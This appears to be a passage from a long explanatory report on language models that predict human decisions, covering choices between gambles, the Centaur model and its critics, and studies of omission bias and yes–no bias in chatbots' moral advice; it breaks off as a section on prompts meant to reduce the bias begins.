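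The explanations mentioned expected value most often, followed by risk aversion. Calculating expected value evidently helps a model predict people's choices, provided it then adjusts for how people depart from expected value. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, didn't learn to calculate expected values in its explanations, and its error was 23 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 13 after ordinary fine-tuning.

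An explanation can be useful without being a true account of how people decide. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with the choices of a program that always maximised expected value, the model's explanations shifted towards expected value but still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, which played no part in those choices. The prompt had said the choices were made by people, so the model probably drew on what it had read about them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on text from before prospect theory would not have discovered the theory this way.

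Outside experiments, people rarely see exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 pairs of gambles described only in words. In one pair, A always pays 1, while B pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so B always pays more. But the verbal description praised A for its consistency and recommended B to risk-takers, so choosing A was reasonable for someone who saw only the description.

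Marantz and Plonsky fine-tuned GPT-4o on 900 pairs and tested it on the other 100. It predicted the majority's choice 87% of the time, with a typical error of 11 points. Prompting models to act as participants, then adjusting their answers to fit human data, gave errors of 13 to 15 points. However, a program that combined psychological theory with machine learning beat the fine-tuned GPT-4o on gambles described in numbers.

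### Reasoning models as gamblers

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles, varying the order, the wording and whether the outcomes were gains or losses. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a program that maximised expected value. For ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. None of the leading models closely matched people's choices, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

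Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, behaved like a chat model after ordinary instruction tuning but like a reasoning model after mathematical training. The researchers chose three pairs of gambles on which people depart strongly from expected value, so the results don't show how large the difference would be on a typical gamble.

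Replacing the stated probabilities with a list of past payouts made every leading model's choices more like people's. The change was small for most reasoning models and large for chat models. People moved closer to maximising expected value when they saw past payouts.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they turned on step-by-step thinking in Qwen3-4B. The model switched sharply from the certain amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher, and it showed little sign of weighing losses more than gains. But it almost always chose known odds over unknown ones, even when the expected values were equal. So a model that maximises expected value when probabilities are stated can still make irrational choices in other situations.

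In a larger set of economic experiments, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Choices between gambles normally count as preferences, so the second finding is hard to reconcile with the results for reasoning models. The difference may come from the choice of models or tasks, or from how much the prompts encouraged calculation.

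### Choosing and forecasting are separate tests

These tests asked reasoning models what they would choose, not what people would choose. The right answers to these two questions can differ, as with the budget anchor. A model should recommend an 80% chance of 4,000 pounds to someone who wants the most money on average, but predict that most people will take a certain 3,000 pounds.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o which gambles it would choose and which people would choose, and got nearly the same answers. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its own choices correlated with expected value at 0.93 and its predictions of people's choices at 0.94. Its choices would be good advice for someone who cared only about average winnings, but its predictions were poor. If the researchers had recorded only its choices, they could have concluded that GPT-4o lacked a human bias and missed that it also failed to predict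 that bias in people.

A reasoning model that maximises expected value for itself might still predict people well, since Zhu's trained model calculated expected values and then adjusted for risk aversion. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the demographic details of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked them to predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than people showed, although o1-mini came closer. Someone who maximised expected value would show no caution, so expecting people to be too rational can't explain these errors.

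Training a model to predict people's choices could also change its own. Zhu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on risk-seeking choices may make it more risk-seeking. A company that trained one model for both forecasting and financial advice would need to ask it, before and after training, what people would choose and what it would choose itself. The most informative gambles would be the roughly one in four from choices13k where most people reject the option with the higher expected value, because on the rest a good forecast and a payoff-maximising choice favour the same option.

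## Centaur: a language model trained on ten million human choices

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen on one kind of decision, the choice between two gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Centaur, on 160 psychology experiments, including choices13k. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, they described Centaur as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can put into words. Most critics have accepted that Centaur predicts well but disputed the other claims made about it.

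### From experiment to transcript

Psych-101, the training data, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues looked for experiments with public records of every choice and rewrote them by hand as text. Each transcript covers one person's session from the instructions to the last result. The experiments include playing slot machines with unknown payouts, remembering letters, forecasting the weather from tarot cards and picking the odd one out of three objects.

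An invented transcript of a slot-machine game might begin like this:

> You will choose repeatedly between two slot machines, F and J. Each choice wins or loses points. Try to win as many points as you can.
>
> You press **F** and get 3 points.
>
> You press **F** and get −4 points.
>
> You press **J** and get 6 points.
>
> You press **J** and get 5 points.

The letters in bold are the person's choices. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts but scored it only on these letters, so it learned to predict what people do in the game rather than how psychologists write instructions or how much each machine pays.

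As Dickerson and colleagues did with the kidney choices, they trained only a small set of extra parameters, called an *adapter*. Each layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, W. The adapter adds a second product:

output = XW + α × X L₁ L₂

L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, L₂ expands these back to full size, and α scales the result. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. The adapter increased the number of parameters by 0.15%. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

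### New people, new stories and new tasks

Accuracy gives a model the same credit for a correct prediction whether it was 51% or 99% sure. Binz and colleagues instead used the *negative log-likelihood*, which depends on the probability p that the model gave to each choice the person actually made. For T choices, it is:

score = −(1/T) Σ ln p

A choice the model gave an 80% probability adds 0.22 to the sum, one given 50% adds 0.69, and one given 10% adds 2.30. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

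| | Centaur | Llama without the adapter | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For the first row, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% (e^−0.44) to the person's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama. Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular tasks. Prospect theory, for example, models choices between gambles. Centaur predicted choices better than these models in all but one experiment.

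This comparison somewhat favoured Centaur. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, whereas here the cognitive models were fitted to one group of people and tested on another. Centaur wasn't fitted to the new people either, but it could pick up their habits from earlier choices in the transcript.

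The experiments in the other rows are increasingly different from those in Centaur's training data. In one Psych-101 game, people fly spaceships to planets in search of treasure. The new cover story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the alternatives did. It also predicted choices reasonably well in a three-option game, although the closest games in its training data had two options. The cognitive model did little better than guessing on that game (1.10), but its settings came from a two-option game. Centaur's training data included no logical reasoning tasks. On these, the typical probability it gave to people's answers was 19%, only slightly higher than Llama's 15%.

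Six further tests used kinds of experiment absent from the training data, and one of them used the Moral Machine's moral dilemmas about driverless cars. Centaur gave people's choices significantly higher probabilities than Llama did. Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, lists moral dilemmas among the contents of Psych-101 in its announcement, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, but according to the *Nature* paper they appeared only in this test.

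It is unclear why training on people's slot-machine choices would help a model predict whom people would save. Centaur may have learned something general, such as how to interpret a transcript or how consistent people usually are. The published comparison is with other language models, so it doesn't show that Centaur would beat a simple program that predicts people will save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. On Schröder's reworded moral scenarios, Centaur did no better than the Llama model it came from.

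### Taking the instructions away

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in people's answers without following the tasks. They altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which it had done best in three ways. The first version had no instructions. The second replaced the instructions with an order to always output J, regardless of the surrounding text. The third contained only the letters people had pressed.

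Centaur's predictions got worse in every version, but less than one might expect. With missing or misleading instructions, it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and Llama on two. With only the letters, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

Past choices alone can make the next one much easier to predict. Suppose someone at the slot machines repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this can assign an 80% probability to the last letter pressed, and its average score will be 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If the person repeats 90% of the time, the score falls to 0.33. The letters also reflect results that no longer appear in the text. Someone who pressed F, F, J, F and then J five times in a row has probably found that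 J pays better, so a reader who had never seen the rules could sensibly predict another J.

When only the instructions are missing, the model has even more information to use. In one of the four tasks, people decide whether to plant trees in a garden. Each line of the transcript describes a tree, gives the person's decision and states how many points it earned or would have earned. A human reader could work out the game from a few such lines. A model may also infer the task from the rest of the text, so predicting well without the instructions is weak evidence that it can't understand them.

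The order to output J is a tougher test, but the transcript still contained people's real choices. Once a person has pressed another key several times, the best prediction is that they aren't following the order. Predictions of the first choice or two would be more revealing, because the transcript wouldn't yet show the person disobeying.

But if instructions are largely redundant, Centaur's high scores are also weak evidence that it understands them. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage over cognitive models came from patterns in the sequence of choices. The *Nature* paper contains a similar result. On choices13k and an experiment about receiving money now or later, Centaur beat the estimated ceiling on prediction because the estimate treated each answer as independent, while Centaur could use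 the person's other answers. When it predicted each answer without seeing the others, it only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half the ceiling.

### Hiding what people saw

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut theory more widely. They trained their own, smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. In one version they kept the layout of every line but replaced the details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". With k options to choose from, they measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

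share retained = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − original score)

If a model's score on a two-option task rises from 0.44 to 0.48, it retains (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 84%. The table averages the results of eight models.

| What the transcript contained | Share retained |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and layout, with the details hidden | −0.12 |
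| Choices, with almost nothing else | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found with Centaur. Hiding what people saw and how many points they won eliminated the models' advantage. This would not have affected a model that only copied patterns in past choices, so the strong version of the shortcut theory, that the models do nothing more than this, is wrong for these models. Xie and Zhu's results for choice history alone held on the two tasks both teams examined, but not on average across all 27 tasks.

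The negative numbers mean that the models did worse than guessing. Missing information alone shouldn't cause that, because a model with no useful information can still give every option the same probability. The unfamiliar transcripts probably led the models to give high probabilities to wrong options. The test therefore shows that the models rely on the details, but it doesn't show how well a model could do if it were trained on choices alone.

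Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in the odd-one-out task, where the trials are unrelated, but it did change them in an experiment where each offer of money depended on the previous answer. The models had evidently learned when order matters, which is much more than repeating the last letter but less than understanding a task as a participant does.

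### Centaur as a participant

In all these tests, the model was given a real person's earlier choices and predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues also used the model to simulate participants in three tasks, where it had to make every choice itself and continue from the results.

One was the two-step task, the usual form of the spaceship game. Each ship usually flies to one planet but occasionally lands on the other. Suppose you take ship F, which usually goes to planet M, but this time it lands on planet S, where an alien gives you treasure. If you repeat the choice that got you treasure, you will take F again, but if you think about where the ships go, you will take the other one, because it usually flies to S. Some people do the first, some the second, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated runs included all three patterns, which is more variety than most models show in the moral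 tests.

In the *horizon task*, another slot-machine game, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. It also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

The third task produced the figure of 64% that often appears in news reports. In the original experiment, people watched others play simple economic games and guessed their next moves. They could learn the strategies of real players but struggled when an equation generated the moves, as The New York Times (2025) explains. Centaur, in the role of observer, guessed 64% of the real players' moves and 35% of the artificial ones. The researchers counted the second figure as a success too, because people also find the artificial player hard to predict. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* presents 64% as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments, which is a different claim.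 (By coincidence, 64% is also the typical probability that Centaur gave to new participants' choices.)

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on more tasks and got worse results. In one, the first of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A program that usually repeats the previous choice can predict a sensible player quite well, because it is wrong mainly when the player switches machines. But when the program plays by itself, the change in odds doesn't prompt it to switch. Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less when playing alone, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end.

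In that test, Centaur was predicting the choices of a simple learning program. But Namazova and colleagues also compared Centaur with human data on the horizon task and found that it played substantially differently from people. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and Centaur didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported a good match on the same task, but they compared one measure of exploration and total points, which can be realistic even when the way of playing isn't. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round.

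The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires players to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A psychologist who used it to try out a new experiment could easily be misled, even if it later predicted real participants' choices well when given their earlier ones.

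### Remembering 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur with questions unlike those in its training data. According to a *Science* article quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. It could also be prompted to respond in one millisecond.

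The digit result arises because a language model has the whole text available while it answers and can still use a digit 200 places back. Psych-101 includes a digit-recall task, and Centaur predicts people's answers to it well. It seems to have learned how people perform on lists of ordinary length, but not a memory limit that would also apply to much longer ones.

The reaction-time result is less clear, because Centaur has no reaction time in the human sense. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty to predict how long people would take, rather than asking it for a time, on the theory that people take longer when several responses are plausible. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's. This shows that Centaur's uncertainty helps predict human hesitation, but not that Centaur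 can simulate a participant under time pressure.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) criticise more broadly how Binz and colleagues tested the model. Psychologists often design an experiment to produce one telling effect, such as the extra exploration in the horizon task. A good average score over millions of choices doesn't show that a model reproduces such effects. Namazova and colleagues' results suggest this worry is justified.

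### Does prediction explain anything?

Psychologists might learn little about the mind even from a model that predicted human choices perfectly. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, told The New York Times that Centaur's ability to predict choices is "a red herring" because the researchers didn't build the model on any theory of cognition.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory is informative because it rules out some results. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes. Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur's method would fit such data just as readily if people produced it. If so, the method's success doesn't favour any particular account of how people think. They didn't test this, but the expectation is reasonable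 for a model with billions of parameters and no built-in limits on memory.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the two-step task without training them on it, and found that some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. They also found that models without such training could match human brain activity about as closely as Centaur. Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur's match with brain activity as a further sign that it was human-like. If quite different systems can match the same data, a match is poor evidence that any of them works as people do.

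In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Orr, Cranford and colleagues go further and claim that Centaur performs only one task, continuing a story about an experiment after reading its beginning. On this view, the 160 experiments are 160 stories, and success on all of them doesn't make Centaur a general model of the mind. This describes the procedure accurately, but someone could similarly say that a human participant only ever reads instructions and presses keys. The argument works only if the differences between human mental processes matter more than the differences within Centaur's calculations, and critics and defenders disagree about whether they do.

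Binz agreed with the critics on one point, telling The New York Times that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box". He suggested using it as a benchmark for theories. The *Nature* paper gives an example, based on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, whose reliability ranged from 90% to 60%, had rated each product good or bad.

The researchers first used DeepSeek-R1 to generate an explanation of people's choices, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the data better than the three rules in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did (the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure where lower is better). They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the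 product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.

They therefore replaced the rule with a compromise between trusting reliable experts and counting everyone equally:

weight of an expert = σ × reliability weight + (1 − σ) × 1

The reliability weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, while the second, third and fourth like product B. Counting positive ratings favours B by three to two. With σ at 0.9, A wins by 1.21 to 1.09. The new rule scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

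This is the best reply to the charge that prediction explains nothing. Centaur explained none of the choices, but the researchers used it to identify the ones that a better theory should predict, so they avoided trying to explain what might have been noise. Orr and colleagues also value Psych-101, as do Bowers and colleagues. The dispute is mostly about whether such a predictor is a step towards a theory of the mind or a tool for people building one.

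### New experiments and smaller models

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested Centaur on unfamiliar tasks again with a larger dataset, Psych-201, which contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Zhu, who had criticised Centaur with Xie, was one of the many researchers who took part. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur improved on its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence that Centaur did more than memorise its training experiments. But the transcripts again contain people's earlier choices, so part of the gain may still come from patterns in the sequence of choices.

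Most other training made models worse at predicting people. Base models did better than versions tuned to follow instructions or to reason, and the gap grew with newer models. Instruction tuning worsened predictions by 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 and by 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The tuned models' answers were less varied, but that was only part of the cause, because their most probable option also matched people's choices less often. Adding facts about a person, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, hardly helped any of the models, much as extra survey answers did little to improve the accuracy of digital twins.

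Centaur's size makes it awkward to use, so Oh and Gobet also tested whether a predictor needs 70 billion parameters. They trained fourteen base models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. For new people in familiar experiments, model size made little difference. Training improved the score of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.528, compared with 0.524 for their own copy of Centaur. With a larger adapter, Qwen3-0.6B matched Centaur. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.44 in *Nature* because Oh and Gobet averaged over tasks instead of individual choices.

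Model size mattered much more on 18 new experiments from Psych-201. The next table shows how much the score improves when a model is ten times as large.

| | New people, familiar experiments | New experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, before training | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3, after training | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, before training | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3, after training | 0.026 | 0.172 |

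After training on Psych-101, larger models lost nearly all their advantage over smaller ones on familiar experiments but kept most of it on new ones. Apparently, a small model can learn how people play a particular game from thousands of examples, but the broader knowledge that larger models acquire from ordinary text helps them predict how people will play a different game.

Training on Psych-101 was also a poor substitute for that knowledge. All fourteen models trained on it beat a Qwen3-14B without that training on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. A psychologist with a new kind of experiment might therefore do better with a large base model than with a small one trained on Psych-101.

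More data of the same kind would probably make little difference. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants, each doubling helped less than the one before. They suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they couldn't test this because they kept all 160 experiments in every version of the training data. For predicting moral decisions, adding moral dilemmas to the training data would probably help more than adding another thousand participants to the slot-machine tasks.

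## Omission bias and yes–no bias in moral advice

A chatbot's moral advice should depend on the user's situation, not on how they phrase the question. Two biases can prevent this. *Omission bias* is a preference for inaction that persists even when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. *Yes–no bias* is a tendency to answer with the same word, "yes" or "no", however the user phrases the question.

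Psychologists have documented omission bias in people for decades. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron had people compare harmful acts with equally harmful omissions. In one story, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a salad dressing containing something his opponent is allergic to, or says nothing when his opponent orders it. His aim and the result are the same in both versions, but many people judged the recommendation more harshly.

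Ilana Ritov and Baron had found a similar reluctance to act in a 1990 study of vaccination. Suppose a disease will kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine prevents the disease but kills 5 in 10,000. Vaccinating halves the risk, yet some people would refuse because a death from the vaccine would be their doing. Participants were even more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was uncertain.

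### One deer, two questions

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual test with a dilemma about a deer. You have hit the deer with your car, and it is lying in the road, badly injured. A friend with you knows how to kill it humanely. In one version your friend waits for your decision, and in the other your friend will kill the deer unless you intervene.

| | Your friend is waiting | Your friend is about to act |
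| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | Will you stop your friend? |
| If you say yes | The deer dies quickly | The deer keeps suffering |
| If you say no | The deer keeps suffering | The deer dies quickly |

A model that favours euthanasia should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and a model that opposes it should answer the reverse. A model that answers no twice leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. A preference for not intervening explains both answers, but a view about which outcome is better cannot. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses, which mean intervening both times, as *action bias*.

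However, a model that says "no" to every question would also answer no twice. Separating the two biases requires questions in which "yes" means doing nothing. The next table shows how three imaginary models would answer an example, adapted from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, in which your roommate needs help around the time of an important call.

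| Situation | Question | Prefers inaction | Always says "no" | Prefers helping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You are on the call | Do you leave to help? | No | No | Yes |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call? | Yes | No | No |
| You are with your roommate | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| You are with your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | No | Yes |

The deer test contains equivalents of only the first and third questions, which the first two models answer identically. Their answers differ on the second and fourth questions.

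### Four studies of people and chatbots

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) varied the situation and the wording. They asked models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, all from 2023 and 2024.

In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do more good than following it, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide. The other nine were collective-action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

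On the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. In many classic dilemmas, such as Footbridge, following a moral rule also means doing nothing, so a model that refuses to push the man might just be following the rule against killing. But Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models also endorsed inaction when acting broke no rule.

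On the collective-action problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. Dolan reports that the researchers warn this may come from training models to be helpful and harmless, and doesn't necessarily reflect deep moral reasoning.

The preregistered second study compared the models with 474 people on reworded dilemmas. The models again showed omission bias. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so the wording of a question could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the only model not biased towards "no".

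The third study, also preregistered, gave 491 participants everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". 404 Media reports that changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Even the least biased model shifted about twice as much as people did.

404 Media also gives figures for omission bias on dilemmas about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

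These figures show both altruism and omission bias. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the models chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A model with omission bias but no extra altruism would have been as far below 50% when helping required action as it was above 50% when helping meant not acting. The models' altruism seems to have roughly cancelled out the effect of their reluctance to act when helping required action, and added to that effect when helping meant not acting.

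Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the studies didn't test whether biased advice affects the people who receive it. An experiment that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl published in 2023 suggests that it can. They found that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced users' judgements.

### How chatbot training may cause the biases

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments. The chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the other two didn't. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, the problem seems to come from training a model as a chatbot rather than from fine-tuning in general.

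The comparison covers only one family of models, and chatbot training has several stages, any of which could have caused the difference. A base model that answers erratically can also appear unbiased, because random answers favour neither action nor inaction.

Maier attributes this to companies training chatbots on people's opinions of their answers, which is a poor way to detect inconsistency. A rater may find a model's advice to stay on a call sensible, and would notice the inconsistency only by comparing that advice with the model's answer to the reworded question. Raters who judge one reply at a time never make that comparison.

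### What attracts a model to "no"

The models' bias towards "no" is surprising because people tend to answer "yes" to yes–no questions regardless of the truth, as Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) note in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Replacing the neutral options A and B with yes and no in English questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

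Newer models vary more. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the summer of 2026. The 20 dilemmas came almost entirely from Cheung's materials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A consistent model should say yes to one question and no to the other. The measure of bias is:

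bias = share endorsing the action when "yes" endorses it − share endorsing it when "no" does

A model that always answers "no" scores −1, one that always answers "yes" scores +1, and a consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning turned off, close to always answering "no".

Some of that came from the order of the options. The prompt ended with "yes or no", and Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the last option. The published figures imply a score of about −0.49 when the prompt said "no or yes" instead. The average of the two scores, −0.70, measures the effect of the word itself, and half the difference between them, 0.21, measures the effect of its position. Turning on reasoning moved the model's overall score closer to zero by 0.70.

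Other models had little or no bias towards "no", and Claude Sonnet 5 had a small bias towards the word "yes". The bias was usually largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, which are also those where a user is most likely to want advice.

One objection to this method is that someone with mixed feelings can honestly neither approve nor oppose. Huang accepts that forced yes-or-no answers can't completely rule out this explanation, but offers evidence that it isn't the main cause of the bias. The bias mostly disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", even though the questions still asked about approving and opposing.

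Tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, however, show how much such results depend on the exact question. Without reasoning, the model scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test. But when Huang used letters for yes and no and varied which letter meant which, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42. When Huang repeated the test with fully reworded questions, as in Cheung's study, this preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

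A simple way to avoid bias towards particular answer words is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang did this for 23,035 responses and had two other models identify which option each response favoured. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses, and they always agreed on what it was. The decisions also agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options (a typical correlation of 0.87). This method addresses the effect of the answer format, but a model could still favour inaction.

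### OMIT's 218 contested dilemmas

Lee and colleagues wanted to test more dilemmas than Cheung's 13 and cover a wider range of moral conflicts. They started with 680 dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset that were chosen because neither option was clearly right. GPT-5 rewrote each dilemma as a pair of questions like the deer questions, and 657 of the pairs were usable.

Next they looked for pairs on which moral theories disagree. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to answer each pair as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist (who asks what nobody could reasonably reject). They kept a pair only if at least one persona consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. In the deer example, one persona might favour euthanasia in both versions and another oppose it in both. The remaining 218 pairs make up the OMIT benchmark.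 The personas were used only to select pairs, not in the test itself.

If a model answers n pairs, its three scores are:

omission bias rate = number of pairs answered no, no / n

action bias rate = number of pairs answered yes, yes / n

frame-consistent rate = number of pairs answered yes, no or no, yes / n

The scores add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
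| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
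| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared (Gemma, Llama and Qwen). But a low omission rate doesn't always mean that a model is consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely answered no to both questions in a pair but had the reverse bias, answering yes to both in 23% of pairs.

Comparing the omission and action rates helps separate bias from random error. A model that answered at random would give double noes 25% of the time, double yeses 25% and consistent answers 50%. A model that strongly favoured one option but made occasional random errors would also give about as many double yeses as double noes. Grok 4.3's two rates were nearly equal, so its inconsistent answers show no clear preference for inaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's inconsistent answers were almost all double noes.

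The choice of dilemmas raised the omission rates. For the eight models in the main test, the average was 30% on the selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all 657 and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues had expected more inaction on contested dilemmas, partly because of Ritov and Baron's finding about uncertain vaccine risks. Gemma-3-12B's 55% is therefore its rate on particularly contested dilemmas and doesn't measure how often it would show the bias in ordinary conversations. OMIT also has no human participants, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

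Because "no" always means inaction in OMIT, its omission rate can also include yes–no bias. This may explain why GPT-4o had one of the lowest omission rates in OMIT but was among the models with strong omission bias in Cheung's study. In the earlier version of that paper, GPT-4o was the only model without a bias towards "no". The dilemmas and prompts also differed between the studies, so this isn't proof. Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would separate the two biases.

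### Four prompts that try to reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of making the eight models think before answering. The table shows the average results.

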